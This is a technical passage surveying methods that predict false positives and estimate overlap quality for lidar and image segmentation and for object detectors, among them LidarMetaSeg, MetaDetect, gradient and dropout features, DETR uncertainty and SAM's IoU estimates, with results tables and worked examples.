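A lidar scanner measures distances with a rotating laser and produces a cloud of points, each with a position and the strength of the reflection. A segmentation network gives each point a class. *False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation* (Colling, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) applies MetaSeg to these point clouds by first turning them into images. Its method, LidarMetaSeg, assigns each point to a pixel according to the point's direction from the sensor. The image has one row for each laser channel and one column for each step of the rotation, so a scanner with 64 channels and steps of 0.08 degrees produces one of 4,500 by 64 pixels. Pixels without a point get the value of a nearby pixel so that gaps don't split segments, but these filled pixels don't count towards a segment's size or IoU.

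LidarMetaSeg uses more features than MetaSeg, 124 for a dataset with 19 classes. For each dispersion measure, it includes the variance over the segment as well as the average. It adds the position, distance and reflection strength of the points, and the share of each class among the pixels that surround the segment. It predicts errors with XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

Colling and colleagues tested the method with three base networks on SemanticKITTI, a lidar dataset from the area around Karlsruhe in Germany. They excluded segments of fewer than ten points, which removed most of the segments but only 1% of the points. They cut the recording into ten consecutive parts and tested on each part in turn. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.912, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for average entropy alone. On nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, it was 0.901, compared with 0.828.

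Removing the scanner's own measurements lowered the AUROC by at most 0.01, so most of the gain over entropy came from the same kinds of information that MetaSeg uses on camera images.

A small selection of features was almost as good as all 124. Colling and colleagues started with no features and repeatedly added the one that raised accuracy most. With RangeNet++ as the base network, accuracy was 81.1% with one feature, 84.0% with five, 85.3% with fifteen and 85.5% with all of them. The first feature added was always the average of *D* or of the *variation ratio*, which is 1 minus the highest class probability. The average probabilities of individual classes were usually added next.

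LidarMetaSeg's predicted probabilities were also fairly well calibrated. When Colling and colleagues sorted segments into ten groups by predicted probability, the predictions differed from the actual frequencies by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points on average, but by 5 to 11 points in the worst group.

A method can have a high AUROC and still flag many correct segments, as the nuScenes results show. Only 10% of the segments in nuScenes were false, compared with about 21% for SalsaNext, the second base network, on SemanticKITTI. The AUROC differed by only 0.01, but the *average precision* (the share of flagged segments that are really false, averaged over all thresholds) was 0.50 on nuScenes and 0.74 on SemanticKITTI. When false segments are rarer, a larger share of the flagged segments are correct, even if the ranking is equally good.

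### Using the neighbouring segments

A segment's surroundings can also indicate an error. A "person" segment surrounded by sky is suspicious even if the network is certain about its pixels. *Uncertainty and Prediction Quality Estimation for Semantic Segmentation via Graph Neural Networks* (Heinert, Tilgner and colleagues, 2024) tests whether information about the surroundings helps predict errors. It turns each segmentation map into a graph whose nodes are segments, with edges between segments that touch. Each node starts with MetaSeg-style features.

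A *graph neural network* then combines the features of connected nodes. In the variant that worked best, each layer averages the features of a segment's neighbours, appends this average to the segment's own features, and multiplies the result by learned weights. With two such layers, information can also reach a segment from its neighbours' neighbours. Another variant, *graph attention*, uses a weighted average instead and learns the weights.

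Heinert and colleagues used 80% of the Cityscapes validation images for training and the rest for testing. One base network was strong, with an average class IoU of 83%. They deliberately trained the other on only 50 images, and it reached 46%. The table shows the AUROC of the error predictors.

| Error predictor | Strong base network | Weak base network |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.951 | 0.832 |
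| Gradient boosting | 0.960 | 0.845 |
| Graph network with all connections removed | 0.960 | 0.847 |
| The same graph network with connections | 0.961 | 0.850 |
| Graph network with two attention layers | 0.880 | 0.808 |

The best graph networks beat logistic regression by 0.011 and 0.018, but the version without connections shows that most of this gain comes from using a more flexible model. Connecting neighbours added about 0.0015 for the strong base network and 0.003 for the weak one.

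Even these small gains may be partly due to selection. Heinert and colleagues chose the network designs by trying 142 of them on the same split of the images, and they counted the best result from each training run. The designs with attention did worst and were unstable. For the strong base network, the AUROC of one of these designs had a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs.

Context may still be useful, but the graph may have little to add because the base network already processes the whole image when it computes its probabilities. An unlikely combination, such as a person in the sky, may already have lowered those probabilities.

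### Which pixel uncertainty to aggregate

MetaSeg accepts any per-pixel measure of uncertainty, and in 2018 Rottmann and colleagues expected better measures to improve it. Their main candidate was *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the base network several times with randomly chosen parts switched off and measures how much the outputs differ. Colling and colleagues later tried this with SalsaNext, a network that provides these uncertainty estimates. Adding the estimates to the other features raised the AUROC only from 0.9116 to 0.9117, although the network had to run many times for each scan. The dispersion measures, which need only one run, apparently already contained nearly all the useful information.

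More recent work on whole images also gives little reason to expect much from repeated runs. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) compared 39 ways of estimating uncertainty for Mask2Former, a widely used transformer-based segmentation network, including Monte Carlo dropout, slightly altered copies of the image and earlier video frames. It also varied the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, and tested on both Cityscapes and VIPER.

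No combination of dataset and backbone gave a consistent improvement over a single run of the same network. Repeated runs helped in some cases, particularly for detecting images with unfamiliar objects, and hurt in others. Using earlier frames required aligning them with the current one, which Smith and Ferrie judged too burdensome for most purposes. Because they summed or averaged uncertainty over an image or a patch, their results do not directly measure how well single segments can be judged.

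MetaSeg can also be used with transformers, as long as the network supplies class probabilities for each pixel. Kang and colleagues fitted an adapted version to SegFormer-B0, a small transformer network, using the same 15 dispersion and size features and the average class probabilities. Mask2Former requires an extra step because it predicts a set of masks, each with its own class probabilities. Weighting these probabilities by the masks gives the values for each pixel.

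How pixel uncertainties are combined may matter more than which uncertainty measure is used. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reducing a map of pixel uncertainties to one number per image, on ten datasets that ranged from street scenes to tissue samples. The usual method, a plain average, was not the best, because it ignores where the uncertainty lies. An average of 0.2 can mean 0.2 everywhere, or 0.8 in one quarter of the image and 0 elsewhere.

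Some common alternatives also have faults. One averages only the pixels above a threshold, so its result can fall when the map becomes more uncertain. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and two pixels have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, the result is 0.9. If the second pixel rises to 0.6, the result falls to 0.75.

Guarino and colleagues therefore added measures of how much of the uncertainty lies in clusters or along edges. Overall, these did better than averaging the uncertainty, but the best one depended on the dataset. The most reliable option was to compute several measures, learn which combinations of values are normal for familiar images, and flag images with unusual combinations.

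MetaSeg already implements part of this advice by separating interior from boundary, and later versions add the variance. In the example above, the variance is 0 for the even map and 0.12 for the concentrated one. But it would also be 0.12 if the uncertain pixels were scattered at random. A feature that measures clustering could therefore still give an error predictor new information, at least in large segments, since a segment of a few dozen pixels has little room for a pattern.

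## Predicting which detected boxes are false positives

A box has only one distribution and one score, so an error predictor for boxes cannot average pixel probabilities as MetaSeg does. The box's four coordinates are plain numbers with no indication of how precise they are. A detector can therefore be confident about an object's class and still put the box in the wrong place, as Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroupEnsemble*.

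In place of the missing pixel probabilities, Schubert and colleagues used the candidate boxes that NMS deletes. If many candidates agree on where an object is, the final box is more likely to be correct.

### MetaDetect's features

For each final box, MetaDetect gathers the candidates that NMS deleted in its favour. It uses these candidates and the box itself to compute 46 features plus one for each class.

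| Features | Number |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates, counting the final box | 1 |
| Coordinates and score of the final box | 5 |
| Class probabilities of the final box | one per class |
| Area and circumference of the final box | 2 |
| Minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the coordinates, score, area and circumference over all the candidates | 28 |
| The same four statistics for the IoU between the final box and the deleted candidates | 4 |
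| IoU between the final box and the best-scoring deleted candidate | 1 |
| Area of the final box divided by its circumference and by the four circumference statistics | 5 |

COCO has 80 classes, so a box there has 126 features. All of them come from a single run of the detector.

Two invented boxes illustrate what the candidates add. Both final boxes measure 40 by 100 pixels and have a score of 0.70. Their candidates have the same size and differ only in horizontal position. The detector's score threshold is 0.3.

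| | Box on a pedestrian | Box on a shrub |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, final box first | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.35 |
| Left edges, in pixels | 400, 402, 398, 403, 397 | 812, 824 |
| Number of candidates | 5 | 2 |
| Mean score | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation of the left edge | 2.3 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Mean IoU with the final box | 0.88 | 0.54 |

A score threshold treats the two boxes alike. A model trained on labelled boxes can learn that five candidates within a few pixels of each other usually indicate a real object, and that two candidates 12 pixels apart often do not.

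The spread of the candidates is harder to interpret than their number. If the developer raised the score threshold to 0.5, the shrub would have only one candidate left, and the standard deviation of the left edge would fall to 0, as if several candidates agreed perfectly. The standard deviation of the scores is even less intuitive, because a higher value tends to mean a more accurate box. On KITTI, with a threshold of 0.01, its correlation with the true IoU was 0.84, the highest of any feature, compared with 0.82 for the score itself and 0.71 for the number of candidates. A likely reason is that a real object has one high-scoring box and many lower-scoring ones, which gives a wide spread, while an isolated false box has a spread of 0.

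A model must therefore consider several features together, which decision trees do well. In all tests by Schubert and colleagues, gradient boosting beat both linear models and a small neural network.

These features can still be misleading. A life-size figure on a poster probably produces as many consistent candidates as a real pedestrian. If two people overlap, NMS may delete a good box for one of them, as it did with the two friends in the street scene. MetaDetect then counts that box as a candidate for the other person, which makes the support for a correct detection look inconsistent.

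### MetaDetect compared with the score

Schubert and colleagues compared MetaDetect with a gradient boosting model that received only the detector's score. The AUROCs below are for a score threshold of 0.5 and are averaged over ten random splits into equal training and test sets.

| Detector and dataset | Score alone | MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.806 | 0.898 |
| YOLOv3, Pascal VOC | 0.877 | 0.931 |
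| YOLOv3, KITTI | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.848 | 0.861 |
| Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | 0.893 | 0.909 |

For YOLOv3 on COCO, MetaDetect reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs of true and false positives from 19% to 10%. For Faster R-CNN, the share fell only from 15% to 14%.

These results come from data that Schubert and colleagues balanced with SMOTE, which places each artificial example between two similar real ones. Balancing makes accuracy easier to interpret because random guessing scores 50% when true and false positives are equal in number. On COCO, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 80.9% for YOLOv3 and from 78.1% to 78.7% for Faster R-CNN.

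Balancing may also have made the gains look larger. The MetaDetect paper does not specify whether the data were balanced before or after the split. If balancing came first, an artificial box in the test set could lie between two real boxes in the training set, and a model with 126 features could exploit this similarity more easily than a model with one. The gain of 0.09 for YOLOv3 on COCO at a threshold of 0.5 is also not typical, since the gain was only about 0.02 at a threshold of 0.3.

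### Gradients as features

MetaDetect uses only the detector's output. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) also uses information from inside the network. The *gradient* of the training loss shows how much, and in which direction, each weight needs to change. A large gradient means that training on the example would change the network a lot.

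A new image has no annotation, so Riedlinger and colleagues use the predicted box as if it were the annotation. They then measure how far the weights would move to fit it. For a final box *b*, the gradient is

*g* = ∇*w* *L*(cand[*b*], *b*)

where *L* is the training loss, ∇*w* means the gradient with respect to the weights *w*, and cand[*b*] is the set of candidates for the box, including the box itself. The second *b* stays fixed while the weights vary.

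Restricting the loss to candidates avoids two problems. If the loss covered the detector's whole output, every other correct detection in the image would count as an error, because the only "annotation" is *b*, and the gradient would mostly reflect the changes needed to unlearn those detections. If the loss covered only the box itself, the coordinates would match perfectly and contribute nothing to the loss.

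The gradient depends on the candidate's confidence score. For example, suppose a weight multiplies an input of 2 to help produce a candidate's raw score, which the network converts into a score *s* between 0 and 1. With YOLOv3's loss, the gradient for this weight is 2(*s* − 1), which is −0.2 for a score of 0.9 and −1 for a score of 0.5. Coordinates contribute similarly, since the loss grows as a candidate moves away from the final box. The gradient thus reflects some of the disagreement that MetaDetect measures, combined with the network's internal values.

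The full gradient has far too many numbers for a small error predictor. Riedlinger and colleagues instead compute separate gradients for each of the last two layers and for the position, score and class parts of the loss. They reduce each gradient to its minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, sum of absolute values and Euclidean length. For YOLOv3, this produces 36 features, which they feed to a gradient boosting model.

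A confident error, such as the figure on the poster, can still have a small gradient, because the network needs hardly any change to fit its own prediction. Riedlinger and colleagues show mathematically that, for classifiers, wrong predictions have larger gradients on average only if gradient size is positively correlated with the model's error rate. Earlier experiments found such a correlation, but it does not hold for every prediction.

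### The cost of gradients

Gradients require extra computation for each box, while Monte Carlo dropout requires it for each additional run. Riedlinger and colleagues compared the number of operations in the last layer. Let this layer have *m* input channels, *n* output channels, a map of *h* by *v* positions and filters *f* pixels wide. Ignoring constant factors, the costs are

- *nhv* + *nmf*⁴ for the gradient of one box
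- *nmhv* for one dropout run.

With 512 input channels, 255 output channels, 26 by 26 positions and filters one pixel wide, this takes about 0.3 million operations per box and 88 million per dropout run. A hundred boxes would take 30 million operations, and thirty dropout runs would take 2.6 billion.

The measured difference is much smaller, because most of the detector's computation is needed in either case and a graphics processor can handle the dropout runs in parallel. In the revised paper that Riedlinger and colleagues published in 2023, YOLOv3 alone processed 43.5 KITTI images per second. The rate fell to 34.8 with last-layer gradients, 31.5 with thirty dropout runs, and 9.2 with an *ensemble* of five separately trained networks.

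The 2023 version also compares the AUROC of these methods for YOLOv3 on COCO. The last column gives the average precision, which here means the share of accepted boxes that are correct, averaged over all thresholds.

| Features | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.830 | 0.623 |
| MetaDetect | 0.872 | 0.694 |
| Gradients | 0.881 | 0.696 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 0.890 | 0.649 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.890 | 0.641 |
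| MetaDetect, dropout and ensemble | 0.911 | 0.738 |
| The same three and gradients | 0.917 | 0.749 |

The 2021 preprint has slightly higher AUROCs for the score (0.838) and dropout (0.896). Neither set of results can be compared with MetaDetect's AUROCs at a threshold of 0.5, because Riedlinger and colleagues kept boxes with much lower scores, about 100 to 150 boxes per image.

This also helps explain why the two columns rank the methods differently. Most of the boxes are poor, and a method raises its AUROC by placing them below the correct ones. Average precision depends more on the boxes at the top of the ranking, where MetaDetect and gradients did better than dropout.

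Combining the methods helped more than choosing the best one. But adding gradients to an error predictor that already used the other three raised the AUROC by only 0.005. Gradients were more useful for predicting IoU.

### Why some detectors benefit more

Riedlinger and colleagues tested the same features on other detectors. RetinaNet, like YOLOv3, predicts boxes in one stage. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions, then classifies them and adjusts their boxes. Cascade R-CNN repeats the second step several times. The table shows the AUROCs on COCO.

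| Detector | Score | MetaDetect | Gradients | MetaDetect and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.830 | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.886 |
| RetinaNet | 0.850 | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.923 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.948 |

The combined result for YOLOv3 and the score result for Faster R-CNN come from the preprint. The 2023 version gives 0.838 for Faster R-CNN's score, apparently a misprint, since that is the preprint's value for YOLOv3. It would make MetaDetect seem to improve Faster R-CNN by 0.075, when the real gain was almost zero.

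The differences arise partly because a better score leaves less room for improvement. Cascade R-CNN's score alone beat every combination of features for YOLOv3. But RetinaNet had a fairly weak score and still gained almost nothing from MetaDetect on COCO, so this cannot explain all of the differences.

The meaning of the score probably matters too. YOLOv3 has a separate score for whether a box contains an object, so its class probabilities add information. In RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, the score is a class probability. On Pascal VOC, predicting false positives from all of YOLOv3's class probabilities instead of the score raised the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.938, about 60% of MetaDetect's gain. On COCO the same change made no difference, so MetaDetect's gain there must come from the candidates or from combining the score with other features.

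Candidates can also help Faster R-CNN if the error predictor runs before NMS. In *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, Zhou and Jia (2026) trained gradient boosting to estimate whether each candidate fits a person. NMS then used this estimate instead of the detector's score to decide which boxes to keep. They tested this on 319 images with 7,246 annotated people from CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes.

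| Method | People found | Unmatched boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own output | 5,684 | 1,342 |
| Best method using only scores and box overlap | 5,848 | 1,387 |
| 138 MetaDetect-style features, applied before NMS | 6,002 | 1,392 |
| 100 other features, applied before NMS | 6,004 | 1,366 |
| 138 MetaDetect-style features, applied after NMS | 5,719 | 1,406 |

The 100 other features consist of class probabilities, the position and shape of the box, and three numbers describing the detector's final boxes nearby. On another 320 images, adding those three numbers increased the number of people Zhou and Jia's method found from 5,719 to 5,994, but also increased unmatched boxes from 1,408 to 1,504. The nearby boxes thus provided useful information that a candidate's own probabilities and shape did not.

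The same kind of information was much less useful after non-maximum suppression (NMS), because NMS had already kept one box per group and a new score could not bring back a better box that had been discarded. Using the information after NMS is closer to the original MetaDetect.

### Why dropout helped in one study and not in the other

Schubert and colleagues also added Monte Carlo dropout to MetaDetect. They inserted a dropout layer before the final convolution in each of YOLOv3's three output branches, retrained the network and ran it ten times per image. In each run, each dropout layer switched off a random half of its inputs. The minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the four coordinates and the score over the ten runs gave 20 more features. These made almost no difference. On COCO, the AUROC was 0.8981 without dropout and 0.8979 with it.

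In the 2021 preprint by Riedlinger and colleagues, adding dropout to MetaDetect raised the AUROC from 0.872 to 0.909 on COCO and from 0.944 to 0.961 on Pascal VOC, but made little difference on KITTI.

They used thirty runs, which measure the variation more precisely than ten. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the error in their estimated standard deviation is about 24% with ten runs and 13% with thirty. The extra precision would improve a feature that was already useful, but it could hardly explain a rise from no gain to 0.037.

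The position of the dropout layers is an unlikely cause. Riedlinger and colleagues put theirs between the last two convolutions of each branch, which seems to be the same place for YOLOv3.

Other differences may matter more. The two groups trained different implementations of YOLOv3, and Schubert and colleagues noticed that their own model's outputs varied little between runs. They also left the class probabilities out of their dropout features, while Riedlinger and colleagues appear to have included them. Riedlinger and colleagues kept more low-scoring boxes, though Schubert and colleagues saw no gain even when they lowered the threshold to 0.1. Neither group changed one factor at a time, so the cause is uncertain.

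Dropout did not help other detectors much either. On COCO, dropout features alone gave an AUROC of 0.858 for Faster R-CNN and 0.770 for RetinaNet, both well below the AUROC of the plain score. Adding them to MetaDetect changed the result by less than 0.003. Riedlinger and colleagues found that the outputs of these detectors varied strongly for all boxes except those with very high scores, so the variation did little to separate true from false positives among the rest.

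### Uncertainty from small changes to the weights

Dropout usually requires retraining, and averaging its runs can give a different box from the one the original detector predicted. In *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems with the *Laplace approximation*, which treats the trained weights as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution of plausible weights. The distribution is wider in directions where changing the weights raises the training loss more slowly.

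The uncertainty of the output then follows from

Σ(output) = *J* Σ(weights) *J*ᵀ

where each Σ is a table of variances and covariances, and *J* states how much each output number changes with each weight. With a single weight, the calculation is simple. If a box edge moves by 3 pixels per unit of weight and the weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, the edge has a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels.

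Computing *J* for a real detector takes a lot of computation because it requires one backward pass through the network for every output number. Zhang and colleagues used CenterPoint, a lidar detector that describes each three-dimensional box by nine numbers. It returned 97 boxes per scan on average, so *J* requires almost 900 backward passes per scan.

Their method, MC-GLM, estimates the result without computing *J*:

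1. It draws a random change to the weights from the bell-shaped distribution and scales it down to a tiny step.
2. It runs the detector with the changed weights.
3. It divides the change in each box by the size of the step.
4. It repeats this ten times and computes how much the results vary for each box.

The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of boxes. The method took 542 milliseconds per scan, compared with 10,636 for the version with backward passes and 525 for ten dropout runs. This makes it practical for offline checks, but fewer than two scans per second is slow for a moving car.

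The uncertainty estimates are less convincing. Using an IoU of 0.4 to define accuracy, MC-GLM marked 40% of the inaccurate boxes as uncertain, while dropout marked only 9%. But MC-GLM also marked many accurate boxes. The published figures imply that it marked more than a third of all boxes as uncertain, and that about 9% of these were inaccurate, compared with 8% of the boxes it marked as certain. The uncertainty measure, which sums the variances of all nine numbers, therefore hardly separates accurate boxes from inaccurate ones on its own. An error predictor might learn more from the separate variances, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

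### Detectors without non-maximum suppression

Transformer detectors in the DETR family don't use NMS, so they have no list of deleted candidates for each final box. They still compute several hundred boxes per image, one for each *query*, a learned vector that the network turns into a prediction. Many of these boxes overlap, but their scores don't have the same meaning as the scores of YOLOv3's candidates.

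*Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) explains why DETR can assign low confidence to accurate boxes. During training, DETR pairs each annotated object with exactly one prediction and treats all the others as background. Training therefore penalizes high confidence in a surplus prediction, even if its box is accurate. On COCO, Park and colleagues found that one prediction per object received a realistic confidence. The surplus predictions often had fairly accurate boxes too, but their confidence was close to 0.

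The training loss leads to this result. Let *P* be the probability that training would pair a certain prediction with the object. If background errors have a weight of 0.1, a typical choice, the confidence that minimises the expected loss is

*P* / (*P* + 0.1(1 − *P*))

When the pairing is certain, *P* and the confidence are both 1 for one prediction and 0 for the rest. If *P* is 0.9 for one prediction and 0.1 for another, the best confidence values are 0.99 and 0.53. The less certain pairing makes the second prediction's confidence much higher.

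Several confident boxes in one place can therefore indicate uncertainty in DETR, while in YOLOv3 they support the detection. An error predictor trained on YOLOv3's candidates would not work on DETR's surplus boxes. A predictor trained on DETR's boxes could learn DETR's pattern, for example from the gap between the two highest scores in the same place. Park and colleagues use a similar contrast to rate whole images rather than individual boxes.

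GroupEnsemble creates a closer substitute for the deleted candidates. It builds on Group DETR, which trains several groups of queries to each detect all the objects in an image. The detector normally keeps only one group after training, but Yang and colleagues keep them all and prevent the groups from exchanging information. With five groups, a clearly visible pedestrian should receive about five confident boxes from a single run.

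GroupEnsemble then clusters boxes that have the same class and overlap strongly. It averages each cluster into a final box, and the spread of the cluster's coordinates indicates how certain the box's position is. An error predictor could use the number of boxes in the cluster and the spread of their scores and positions, much as MetaDetect does. In tests on street scenes and everyday photographs, Yang and colleagues found GroupEnsemble's uncertainty estimates about as good as those from dropout. Combining GroupEnsemble with dropout beat an ensemble of separately trained networks on several measures.

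The method requires a detector trained with several query groups. The groups also share image features and most of their weights, so they can all make the same mistake.

Some NMS-free detectors offer an easier solution. YOLO26, for example, can still optionally output 8,400 candidates, from which a developer could compute MetaDetect's features directly.

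## Estimating overlap with the true object when no annotation exists

Under the segment rule, meta classification gives the same label to a segment that covers a pedestrian exactly and one that overlaps only the pedestrian's elbow. Meta regression has to distinguish the two, usually from the same features that meta classification uses.

### The size of a typical error

For this task, Rottmann and colleagues replaced MetaSeg's logistic regression with linear regression, which uses the weighted total directly as the estimate of the adjusted IoU. In the table, the typical error is the standard deviation of the difference between the estimated and true values.

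| Base network and data | Typical error, all features | R², all features | Typical error, entropy alone | R², entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception65, Cityscapes | 0.182 | 0.75 | 0.259 | 0.49 |
| MobilenetV2, Cityscapes | 0.130 | 0.81 | 0.215 | 0.49 |
| Slice-by-slice network, brain tumours | 0.149 | 0.84 | 0.178 | 0.77 |
| Network using neighbouring slices, brain tumours | 0.171 | 0.80 | 0.197 | 0.73 |

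Suppose the regression predicts an IoU of 0.6 for segments from Xception65. If its errors are normally distributed with the same spread at every predicted value, about two-thirds of these segments have a true IoU between 0.42 and 0.78, 95% have one between 0.24 and 0.96, and about 29% fall below 0.5. The estimate is therefore precise enough to separate good segments from poor ones, but not to reliably distinguish an IoU of 0.6 from 0.7. For MobilenetV2, the two-thirds range narrows to 0.47 to 0.73.

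The bell curve probably underestimates how often large errors occur. A quarter of Xception65's segments have an IoU of exactly 0. If one of them gets an estimate of 0.6, the error is more than three standard deviations. Under the bell curve, that should happen less than once in a thousand segments, but false segments with high estimates are likely to be more common.

### Why the weaker network is easier to assess

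R² depends on how much the true IoU varies as well as on the size of the errors:

R² = 1 − (typical error)² / (standard deviation of true IoU)²

Solving this for the published figures gives a standard deviation of about 0.36 for Xception65, 0.30 for MobilenetV2 and 0.37 for the slice-by-slice brain network. These differences explain why the brain network has the highest R² even though MobilenetV2 has the smallest error. If MobilenetV2's segments varied as much as the brain segments, the same error of 0.130 would give an R² of 0.88.

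MobilenetV2 has a higher R² than Xception65 because the errors in predicting its IoU are smaller. Its IoU values also vary less, which on its own would lower R². Rottmann and colleagues don't explain the smaller errors, but their correlations suggest a reason. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in IoU that a single feature explains in a linear formula.

| Feature | Xception65 | MobilenetV2 |
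|---|---|---|
| Average *D*, interior | 73% | 68% |
| Average entropy, whole segment | 49% | 49% |
| Pixels per boundary pixel | 26% | 51% |
| Number of boundary pixels | 20% | 39% |
| Number of pixels | 9% | 23% |

The dispersion measures explain no more for the weaker network than for the strong one, but the size features explain about twice as much. Small and thin segments from MobilenetV2 are apparently poor more often, while Xception65 also gets many small objects right. (The shares overlap, so they can't be added up.)

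For MobilenetV2, the number of pixels per boundary pixel alone explains half of the variation in overlap, without using the network's probabilities. A high R² may therefore partly reflect that large segments overlap the true object better than small ones do. R² could be much lower for small segments, so someone who mainly cares about distant pedestrians should compute it separately for those.

### Estimating the IoU of boxes

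Estimates for boxes have been less accurate, at least when the detector keeps only boxes that score 0.5 or more. Schubert and colleagues obtained the following R² values at this threshold with gradient boosting.

| Detector and dataset | Score alone | MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 0.397 | 0.449 |
| YOLOv3, Pascal VOC | 0.347 | 0.385 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.232 | 0.279 |
| Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | 0.484 | 0.543 |
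| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.418 | 0.433 |

Even with all its features, MetaDetect leaves between 46% and 72% of the variation in IoU unexplained. One likely reason is that the threshold removes many of the worst boxes, which narrows the spread of IoU (lower thresholds give higher R² values).

MetaDetect's gain over the score is also smaller than it looks in at least one case. For YOLOv3 on KITTI, gradient boosting on the score alone does worse than linear regression, which reached 0.419. Against the linear regression, MetaDetect's gain falls from 0.052 to 0.030.

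The 2021 preprint by Riedlinger and colleagues reports R² for combinations of features, again for YOLOv3. These values are not comparable with the ones above because the preprint uses much lower score thresholds.

| Features | COCO | Pascal VOC | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.347 | 0.454 | 0.789 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 0.459 | 0.597 | 0.821 |
| MetaDetect | 0.464 | 0.590 | 0.859 |
| Gradients | 0.480 | 0.616 | 0.854 |
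| MetaDetect and dropout | 0.542 | 0.655 | 0.866 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.686 | 0.881 |

On COCO, the full combination explains about a third of the variation that the score leaves unexplained. Gradients add 0.026 on COCO and 0.031 on Pascal VOC beyond what the other two sets provide.

### Removing poor segments from photographs of cars

A quality estimate is most useful if someone can act on it. Küchler, Kröll and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation*, tested such estimates at a company that processes motor insurance claims. Their base network divides customers' photographs into 70 kinds of car part. Reflections or dirt often cause it to predict small false segments, such as an air intake on a wheel rim.

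They counted a segment as good if more than half of its pixels lay on the correct part. This measure ignores how much of the part the segment misses, because finding a dent on a precise but incomplete door segment is usually enough to calculate a repair cost. They trained a gradient boosting model on about 3,000 images and tested it on about 1,000 others.

A model given MetaSeg-style averages, a gradient measure for each pixel, and the segment's relative size and class reached an AUROC of 0.915. Without size and class, it reached 0.89. Adding standard deviations and separate averages for interior and boundary raised the AUROC by only 0.001. Although the model was trained only on yes-or-no labels, its output had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the IoU.

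The company's software then removes segments that the model rates as poor. If a single other segment surrounds the poor one, the software gives the poor segment's pixels the surrounding class. Otherwise, it labels them as background. For example, a reflection on a door that the network had labelled as moulding becomes part of the door.

Removal raised the mean IoU per image from 0.50 to 0.66, but most of this gain comes from dropping classes that aren't in the image, not from better outlines. The measure gives every class equal weight, and an absent class has an IoU of 0 however few pixels the network assigns to it. Suppose the network finds 11 classes that are in the image, with an IoU of 0.8 each, and 6 that are not. Removing five of the false classes raises the mean from 8.8/17, or 0.52, to 8.8/12, or 0.73, although no outline has changed.

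The effect on coverage is easiest to see in the number of classes per image:

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted classes | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| Wrongly predicted classes | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Share of predicted classes that are correct | 64% | 88% |

Coverage counted this way falls to 69%, but coverage counted in pixels stays much higher because most of the removed segments are small. The error predictor removes an average of 0.6 correct classes per image, so in roughly half of the images it deletes a part that the network had found. The mean IoU fell in 2.6% of the images, usually because the error predictor removed a small, correct segment from inside a larger false one.

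### Networks that estimate their own IoU

Some networks are built to estimate the quality of their own predictions. Jiang and colleagues presented an early example for boxes, IoU-Net, in 2018. Riedlinger and colleagues describe it as a two-stage detector that learns to predict the IoU of its own boxes.

A network can also calculate an estimate from its pixel probabilities without learning anything extra. Nizar et al. (2026), in *CoRef-DETR*, a method for outlining objects under water, divide the expected shared area by the expected combined area:

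*q* = (sum of *p* inside the mask) / (number of mask pixels + sum of *p* outside the mask)

where *p* is the probability that a pixel belongs to the object. If a mask has 1,000 pixels with a probability of 0.9, and another 500 pixels around it have a probability of 0.2, *q* is 900/(1,000 + 100), or 0.82. Mask2Former uses the average probability inside the mask, here 0.9, which ignores any part of the object that the mask may have missed.

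The formula is only as good as the probabilities, and Nizar et al. note that the value comes with no guarantee of calibration.

The most widely used built-in estimate is that of the Segment Anything Model (SAM; Kirillov et al., 2023). SAM outlines whatever object a user marks with a click or a box, without naming its class. A user who clicks on a shirt may want the shirt or the whole person, so SAM produces three masks, and a small part of the network estimates the IoU of each. Users normally keep the mask with the highest estimate. *BALD-SAM* (2026) applies this rule to all three generations of the model.

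*UncertainSAM* (Kaiser, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2025) trains small add-on networks on the internal numbers from which SAM produces its masks and IoU estimates, leaving SAM itself unchanged. One add-on is a meta regressor for the mask that SAM selects. Others estimate the IoU that a larger version of SAM or a more careful set of clicks would reach, so a user can judge whether either is worth the effort. The add-ons matched or beat existing methods and a much slower one that combines many runs with altered images, different clicks and several model sizes.

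SAM's own IoU estimates are not always highest for the best of its three masks. *SAMRefiner* (2025) attributes this to the part of SAM that estimates IoU not being trained specifically on the objects a particular user wants to outline. It adds a few trainable weights and trains SAM to rank highest the mask that best fits a rough existing one. This needs no new annotation, but it improves the order of the estimates rather than their values.

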